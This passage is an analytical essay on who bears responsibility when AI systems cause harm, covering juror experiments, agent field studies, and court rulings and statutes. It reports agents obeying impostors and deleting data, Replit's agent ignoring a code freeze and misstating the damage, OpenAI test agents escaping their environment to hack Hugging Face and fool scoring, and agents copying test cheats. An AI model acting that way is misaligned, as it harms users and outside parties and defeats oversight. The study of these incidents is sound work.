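*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where people place fault when they cannot assign it to an AI system. In the experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors, each judging two cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal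 person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division.

Three jurors had started with the same figures for one case, 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers were:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first juror moved all of the AI's share to the company. The second kept the other three parties' shares in nearly the same proportions as before. The third blamed the company less than at the start and the victim more than twice as much. Nguyen and colleagues call it leakage when the AI's share reaches the victim or the user. If the company ought to absorb the whole share, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) showed leakage. If keeping the proportions is acceptable, 26 of 95 (27%) did.

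The lower figure is safer because the higher one counts the second juror's natural answer as a failure. Even the lower figure may be too high, since some jurors would probably have changed their answers if asked the same question twice, and the study had no group that was asked twice. The study does show that blame can shift from a machine to people other than the nearest employee. At the benefits office, for example, some people might decide that the woman should have marked the back pay more clearly.

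### Public opinion as evidence of who deserves blame

Vignettes let researchers change one detail and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible with real accidents. They are better evidence of how people judge strangers than of how they would act themselves. Awad and colleagues note that differences between hypothetical and real responses are mostly in people's own conduct. But people reading a vignette know that nobody died, and they judge it without photographs, lawyers or other people's views. The delegation tasks involve real lies for real money, but the die-roll task involves at most 60 cents.

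With those limits, the experiments can help to predict how people will assign blame, but it is disputed whether they also help to show who deserves it. Carro and Lagnado point out that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, which makes ordinary judgements part of the legal standard. Lima and colleagues, in their work on punishment, cite the worry that the law will stop influencing people's behaviour if legal responsibility departs too far from what they recognise as responsibility. Some philosophers go further and treat responsibility as a practice that people have created for their own purposes. On that view, it may be impossible for everyone to be wrong about who is to blame.

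The opposing view is that people's judgements are biased and that institutions exist partly to correct them. Awad and colleagues take this view when they warn that the public will "under-react" to faults in automated cars and recommend federal rules in place of jury decisions. To call this an under-reaction, they must have some idea, independent of the survey, of how much blame the carmaker deserves. Similarly, critics of the retribution gap say that people can learn to control a wish to punish machines, so no one is obliged to satisfy it.

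One of Carro and Lagnado's results could reflect either a bias or good judgement. In a fourth study, they added a developer who had released the AI system without testing whether it could attack banks. Participants rated everyone on separate scales, so they could blame the developer without blaming anyone else less. They still gave the user lower ratings than earlier participants had given in a story with no developer, even though the new story added that the user had left the system unsupervised. If Kiener is right that responsibility is not a pie, this looks like a mistake. But participants may have reasoned that the user was entitled to assume somebody had tested the product, and did not know of a danger that the developer should have found. Ignorance would then be an ordinary excuse, and the caseworker could offer it too if the supplier had never tested the assistant on back pay. Researchers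 could test this explanation by telling participants that the user knew about the missing tests. If people still blamed the user less, they would be treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided.

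## Incidents and field studies of AI agents at work

Real AI agents leave records that are longer and less tidy than the stories in those experiments, which stated exactly what each party had done. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a program that runs commands, so it can plan and act over many steps. If the benefits assistant were an agent, it might request missing payslips, decide the claim, send the letter and update the payment system before the caseworker saw anything.

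A benchmark usually gives a model one user and a task with a known answer, then resets everything. At work, an agent may get instructions from several people with different rights over it, and it can take actions that nobody can reverse. Often there is no known right answer, so people have to decide afterwards what the agent should have done. Watching agents in these conditions can reveal failures that no benchmark designer thought of, but it is a poor way to find out how common those failures are.

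### Agents that took orders from strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study of six AI agents. Each agent had an email account, files for storing memories, and access to the chat service Discord. It could run commands freely on its own virtual machine and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner who had set it up and had final authority over it, but other people could also write to it. Twenty AI researchers took part and were encouraged to try to break the agents.

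One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that there was a secret, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it eventually suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash wiped the email setup on its machine and reported that the secret was gone. When Ash's owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website, the email was still there.

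Ash asked for confirmation, so it seems to have recognized that the step was drastic. But it asked the person who wanted the email deleted rather than the owner, who had to reinstall everything. Asking for confirmation only protects people if the request goes to someone with the authority to decide.

Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lay with the researcher, the agent Ash, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software that gave Ash such wide powers, or the company that trained the model. Parts of the question seem easier than they suggest. The researcher knew that the account was not hers and pushed until Ash complied, so outside an experiment she would be the first person to blame. The owner would also have to explain why strangers were allowed to instruct an agent that could run any command. This looks more like a problem of many hands, with responsibility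 spread across several people, than a responsibility gap.

In another test, a researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their Discord name to the owner's. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused again. The researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. There Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its memory files on request and let the impostor reassign control over it. Khullar and colleagues recommend new conversations because they free a model from its earlier commitments, but the new channel also removed Ash's suspicion. The impostor is the obvious person to blame for the deletion, but whoever configured Ash could have reduced the risk by putting the owner's permanent ID in its instructions.

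A third case went better. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, two agents with the same owner, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their files. Mira then asked the owner how strict it should be and said it would stop complying with such requests. Mira consulted the right person, but only after it had acted and Doug had objected. The two agents' agreement was not always reliable. When someone emailed them that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, they asked that same account to confirm it was genuine.

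Shapira and colleagues conclude that, under current designs, responsibility for what such agents do can be neither clearly assigned nor enforced. By responsibility they mean the accountability of people and institutions, and they do not claim that the agents are moral agents. In their view, the agents did not reliably understand whom they served, who else their actions affected or when a task was beyond them. They want builders and deployers at least to state what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures it will miss. Some safeguards would not require better agents. For example, Ash's software could have required the owner's approval before any command that wiped an account.

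### What an apology accomplished

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose tools build software from instructions in ordinary language. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and ignoring an explicit instruction to wait for human approval. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had destroyed months of work in seconds.

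The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he recovered it anyway. In its apology, the agent was right that it had broken an instruction but overstated the damage, and Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed it. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's account.

Tom's Hardware reports that the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the disaster 95 out of 100. Like the fluent self-criticism in Lee's study, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of what led to the mistake.

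In its apology, the agent acknowledged that it had wronged Lemkin and identified an instruction he could ask about. It could not issue a refund or redesign the product, so those tasks fell to people at Replit. The chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and an inquiry. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Separating the databases would protect the next customer even if the agent remained just as likely to ignore an instruction.

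An apology can also make things worse. Ash published a post naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. He rejected each offer and demanded more, until Ash had deleted the researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept replying. When its owner said it could stay, it immediately dropped its promise to leave.

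Shapira and colleagues say that the agent Ash confused making amends with obedience. It did set one limit by refusing to delete its whole memory file. But someone who meant an apology would have some idea of what amends they owed, and would not expect that to depend on who had spoken last.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their usual safeguards off, when agents running on them broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

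| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes some repairs and later lets the tests resume |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
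| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents are responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face found and stopped the attack before the company running the agents knew about it. Hugging Face had even reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

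Many of the agents recognised that something was wrong. The research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over harming an outside company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although, as in Ash's case, the permission came from someone with no right to give it. Other agents refused to take part.

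By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, the agents that refused seem to have responded to reasons, at least on that occasion. The one that paused recognised a good reason to stop, then gave it up because of a message that did nothing to answer it. (This assumes that the agents' written reasoning reflects what drove them, which it may not.)

OpenAI answered for the attack as a company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It is harder to say who inside OpenAI should have acted. One team had seen warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response. If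 no one had both the information and the authority to stop the tests, perhaps no individual was to blame, but the company could still be at fault for not getting the information to people who could act on it.

The outside investigation could not settle this, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned remedies. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it notes otherwise. METR also says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions but not its conclusions. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did during the attack, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff did.

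OpenAI withdrew the prototype from research use and paused some training. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they train or take tests with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it, which addresses the failure between May and July most directly.

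OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but the company was testing the monitoring on an incident it already understood. To address why the agents kept going, OpenAI is also now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task looks broken or impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

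### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some agents at OpenAI changed course after reading other agents' messages, but an incident cannot show what they would have done without those messages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of influence in 17 controlled experiments, most of them with a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It was instructed not to cheat, and to stop and explain if it could not do the task properly. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

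Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted cheats and varied the labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

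If an investigator caught the tenth agent in such a team cheating, replacing it with a fresh copy of the same model would probably achieve little, because the copy would read the same record. Finding the first agent that cheated may not identify a culprit either. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, and Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. Whoever wrote the sentence and whoever let a faulty test decide what was accepted therefore contributed to the cheating, even though an investigator would find it only in the agents' code.

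This does not excuse the models or their developers. Every agent was instructed not to cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Both the model and its surroundings affected what the agents did, and on Kiener's view, finding fault with the instructions does not reduce the developer's share of responsibility. Self-attribution bias doesn't explain the copying, since agents copied a cheat more often when it appeared as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than when it appeared as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

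An honest agent's warning helped much more if it came early, before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted. A benefits office whose agents learn from previously approved letters would similarly have reason to catch a wrong refusal before its software marks the letter as approved. It is uncertain how far the result applies to other work, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Even within the study, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another.

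### Counting failures

By the summer of 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents carried out and how many failures nobody noticed.

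Joining the attack looks rare or nearly universal, depending on which agents are counted. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test, that about 1,200 used the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attackers were therefore at most a few per cent of the agents launched, but 58% of those that used the board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

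*Agents of Chaos* does not report failure rates, because its researchers wanted to show that certain failures could happen, and one example of each was enough. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt.

Accounts of incidents also come largely from people with something at stake. Much of the Replit story comes from Lemkin's own posts. In its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR later found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scoring system. OpenAI's first account may have been an honest mistake, since the company called its findings preliminary. Records kept by outsiders can be wrong too. An AI-generated entry in an international incident database, OECD's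 *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

A mistaken refusal of benefits would probably never reach such a database, because the woman might not know that the rules excluded her back pay. To find out how often such mistakes happened, the office would have to recheck a random sample of its letters, including ones nobody had complained about.

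## Court rulings, statutes and contracts that assign responsibility

If the woman learns that the refusal was wrong, she may win her back payments on appeal simply because she met the income rule. Courts and lawmakers often decide who pays for an AI system's mistake without deciding who deserves blame.

### Statements by a company's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay.

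Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though the airline may never have put it that way. He answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

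Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Rivers based his finding of negligence mainly on the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. He had no evidence about how the chatbot had been built or tested. The ruling therefore makes the company pay without establishing which of its staff, if any, had been careless.

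Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, but the decision's own figures give C$670.88. Two of its sums are each wrong by C$10, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, which shows that having a person make a decision does not guarantee correct arithmetic.

The case has little authority as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the airline never produced the contract terms it said protected it. A better-prepared company might argue that a prominent warning made it unreasonable to rely on the chatbot. That argument would resemble Löhr's oven example, in which Amazon had warned that its device was still learning. The warning would affect whether the customer should have believed the statement, but the statement would still be the company's.

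### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German court has held a company liable for an AI system's statements without requiring negligence. In LG München I (2026), two publishers complained about the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the summary answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

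On 28 May 2026 the Munich court issued an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating most of these claims. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. Under German law, the victim of such a statement can demand that whoever caused it stop, even if that person was not at fault. An ordinary search engine is partly exempt because it only helps users find other people's pages, and it normally has to act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation.

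The court held that this exemption did not cover the summaries. The AI had organised the material in its own words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also noted that people can use the internet without such summaries but could hardly use it without search results.

Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a reader's ability to check a statement does not usually free whoever made it from liability. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. A supplier that sells the benefits assistant as a way to save time would face the same problem if it relied on the caseworker to check everything.

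One passage describes something close to a responsibility gap. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false claims. If Google had to correct only obvious violations, the publishers would have had no adequate remedy for less obvious ones. The court avoided this gap by attributing the summary to Google. It did not need to find fault because the publishers wanted an order to stop rather than damages, which would normally have required fault.

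The ruling may not last, because Google was set to appeal it, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno describes similar reasoning by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to consider the question in the Hamm case.

### Dividing fault between a driver and a carmaker

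When several parties contribute to a harm, a jury may have to assign each a percentage of the fault. In April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. His foot was on the accelerator as he reached for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

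Florida generally requires each defendant to pay only its own percentage of the compensation. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla. The amounts in millions of dollars were:

| | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 59.00 | 70.00 | 129.00 |
| McGee's share (67%) | 39.53 | 46.90 | 86.43 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.47 | 23.10 | 42.57 |
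| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200.00 |
| Tesla's total | | | 242.57 |

The jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault, about twice Tesla's share, but Tesla owes $243 million, almost three times McGee's $86.43 million share of the compensation. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so his share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed without making him pay anything more. If he settled for less than $86.43 million, the plaintiffs would not recover the difference. Under joint and several liability, Tesla alone could have owed all $129 million in compensation on the same finding of fault.

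The percentages add up to 100 because the victims should receive full compensation only once. Kiener can accept this and still deny that moral responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided. A jury that thought both the driver and the company behaved terribly would still have to divide the damages between them.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, adds that carmakers will avoid new safety technology if offering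 one feature makes them liable for leaving out others.

That worry is reasonable, but unlike a seat belt, driver assistance can tempt people to stop watching the road. In *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Curley (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue on appeal that the jury heard enough evidence that the Tesla driver was misled about Autopilot's safety. If they are right, some of McGee's carelessness resulted from what Tesla had led him to believe. Similarly, some of a caseworker's carelessness would result from his training if it had taught him to trust the assistant's sums.

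The punitive award is closest to a judgement of moral blame. According to Tesla's motion, Florida law allows such an award against a manufacturer only for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla denies showing such disregard. It also argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or $127.71 million, and that the US Constitution limits them to that share, $42.57 million.

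The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on November 9 that the company was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict.

### The lawyer who signs

Courts have been stricter with professionals who sign unchecked AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, passenger Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and its output included several court decisions that did not exist. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, the answer was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing without reading the cases it cited.

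In June 2023 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. Judges in many other cases have since punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI system made up.

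Here the lawyers who had to pay were also the people Judge Castel blamed. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the invented cases after the court had questioned those cases. The outcome might have been different if they had made an honest mistake and corrected it at once. Showing that ChatGPT had misled them would not have excused them, because checking that a case exists is part of a lawyer's job.

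The caseworker also signed something he had not checked, but he had less control over his situation than LoDuca did. A lawyer can usually look up a handful of cases before filing, or ask the court for more time. The caseworker's managers had given him forty files for the day. A rule that whoever signs is responsible is easy to apply, and it gives people a reason to check. But if managers can set the workload without sharing the responsibility, the rule also makes the signer a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for errors he had little power to prevent.

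### What a claimant must prove

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists four parties who may stand behind a harmful AI agent: the developer of the model, the vendor that turned it into a product, the business that gave it access and a task, and the employee who started it. In American law, a victim has three main ways to reach one of them:

| Legal route | What the victim must show | Difficulty with AI |
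|---|---|---|
| Agency | Someone acting for the company did wrong within the role it gave them | The law does not treat a program as an agent, so nobody may have done the wrong |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury | Showing which precautions were reasonable and that they would have prevented the harm |
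| Product liability | A product with a defect or inadequate warnings, which caused the harm | Showing that software counts as a product and how a safer version would have worked |

Agency is the easiest legal basis for responsibility to misunderstand, because "agent" means something different in law than in "AI agent". An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright. A company therefore cannot argue that its AI agent exceeded its authority, as it sometimes can with an employee.

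A company that uses an AI tool is not automatically liable for harm the tool causes, just as a ladder's owner does not automatically pay when someone falls off it. Dickinson Wright therefore goes too far in concluding that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". Treating AI as a tool stops a company from blaming the AI, but it also means there is no employee whose wrong the company must pay for, so the victim may have to show that the company itself was careless or that the product was defective. Contracts are simpler, because nearly every US state has adopted a law under which a deal made by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no person reviewed it.

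A company can still be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against a supplier of AI hiring tools. The claim treated the supplier, not its software, as the employers' agent.

Negligence comes closest to ordinary ideas of blame, but courts judge conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, so someone can be negligent while doing their best. At the benefits office, the woman's lawyer might ask whether anyone had tested the assistant on irregular payments, and whether such a test would have exposed the problem with back pay. The woman's case against the office might be weaker if the supplier had hidden a poor test result from it.

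Product liability depends more on the product than on its maker's conduct. Florida's courts, for example, ask whether a car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, but the plaintiff still had to prove them.

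None of these rulings, statutes or contracts assigns responsibility to the model itself. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that the lawyer Aaron Rieke told technology companies at a panel discussion that lawyers are pursuing them rather than the model.

### European rules on defects and oversight

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

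The directive also makes defects and causal links easier to prove. If a manufacturer refuses to comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

Under the directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This nearly answers Matthias's argument about the learning lift, but the manufacturer must pay even if he was right about blame. Lawmakers can defend this on the ground that the manufacturer profits from the product and can insure against its failures.

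The directive would probably not help the woman at the benefits office, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as an unpaid benefit. If the refusal led to a medically recognised psychological injury, she might have a claim, but she would still have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

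A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Under certain conditions, a court could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that a business or public office used AI carelessly therefore depend mostly on each country's own law.

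The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits, and these would probably include the assistant. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

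On paper, this makes managers share the duty with the caseworker who signs. An office that gave him forty files and no training on the assistant's weaknesses would struggle to show that it had supported him. But the experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that knowing about automation bias is enough to overcome it. An office could also meet the wording of Article 14 and still send wrong letters.

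The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the part the AI system played. The office must give this explanation whether or not the assistant can explain itself accurately. The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions.

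### American statutes and bills

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still raise other defences. For example, a supplier could argue that its assistant did not cause the refusal, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that the office was more at fault.

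AB 316 stops a company from avoiding liability just by blaming its software, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. If nobody was careless and nothing was defective, the victim may recover nothing.

Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires a guilty state of mind. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentional unauthorised access to computers. No one at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law, and OpenAI is contesting the suit. Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and Sam Altman personally.

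On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop them.

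Under the bill, liability depends on what people knew and did before the attack rather than on whether anyone intended it. This resembles the philosophers' idea of a benighting act, an earlier failure that leaves someone ignorant. A developer that chose not to test an agent's hacking abilities could not easily plead ignorance if it had other reasons to suspect them. The phrase "had reason to know" goes further than some philosophers would, because a developer could face prison for ignorance it did not know it was risking. That standard may be acceptable for a fine or compensation but is harder to justify for a criminal sentence.

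Hawley defends the bill by saying that agents are products and that those who make them recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he predicts that companies would train agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable. This argument about incentives would hold even if nobody at a company deserved blame for a particular attack.

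The bill had not become law by November 9, when Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes". It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, and the senators would then have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly opposed more AI regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that act on their own.

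### Contracts that move the cost

Companies can assign liability by contract without waiting for lawmakers. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" when the provider's AI makes a mistake. The firm sees a conflict between such terms and Hawley's bill, which would place more liability on developers.

A contract of this kind mainly binds the companies that agreed to it. Suppose an AI agent wrongly cancels a customer's insurance and the customer wins $100,000 from the insurer. If the model caused the error, the insurer might want to recover some of the money from the model's provider, and the contract could prevent that. But the customer never agreed to the contract, so it would not stop her from suing the provider if the law gave her a claim. For defective products, the revised EU directive explicitly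 bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the person harmed.

It can make sense to put the cost on the business customer, because the customer knows what it is using the model for, and a provider whose model drafts both recipes and medical letters cannot inspect every use. The benefits office, for example, could test the assistant on its own past files, which the provider has never seen. But the customer usually cannot examine how the model was trained or correct its faults. A provider that bears none of the cost of these faults has less reason to find them, although it may lose customers if there are too many.

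A provider can share the blame for an error even if its contract calls the customer "solely responsible." If the provider knew that its model often miscounted excluded income and kept quiet, the contract might protect it from financial liability, but the provider would still owe people an explanation.

### Whether an AI system should be a legal person

Courts could in theory make an AI system itself pay if it were a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, although they are not generally thought to have feelings. The law could therefore give an AI system this status without deciding whether it is conscious or meets philosophical conditions for responsibility.

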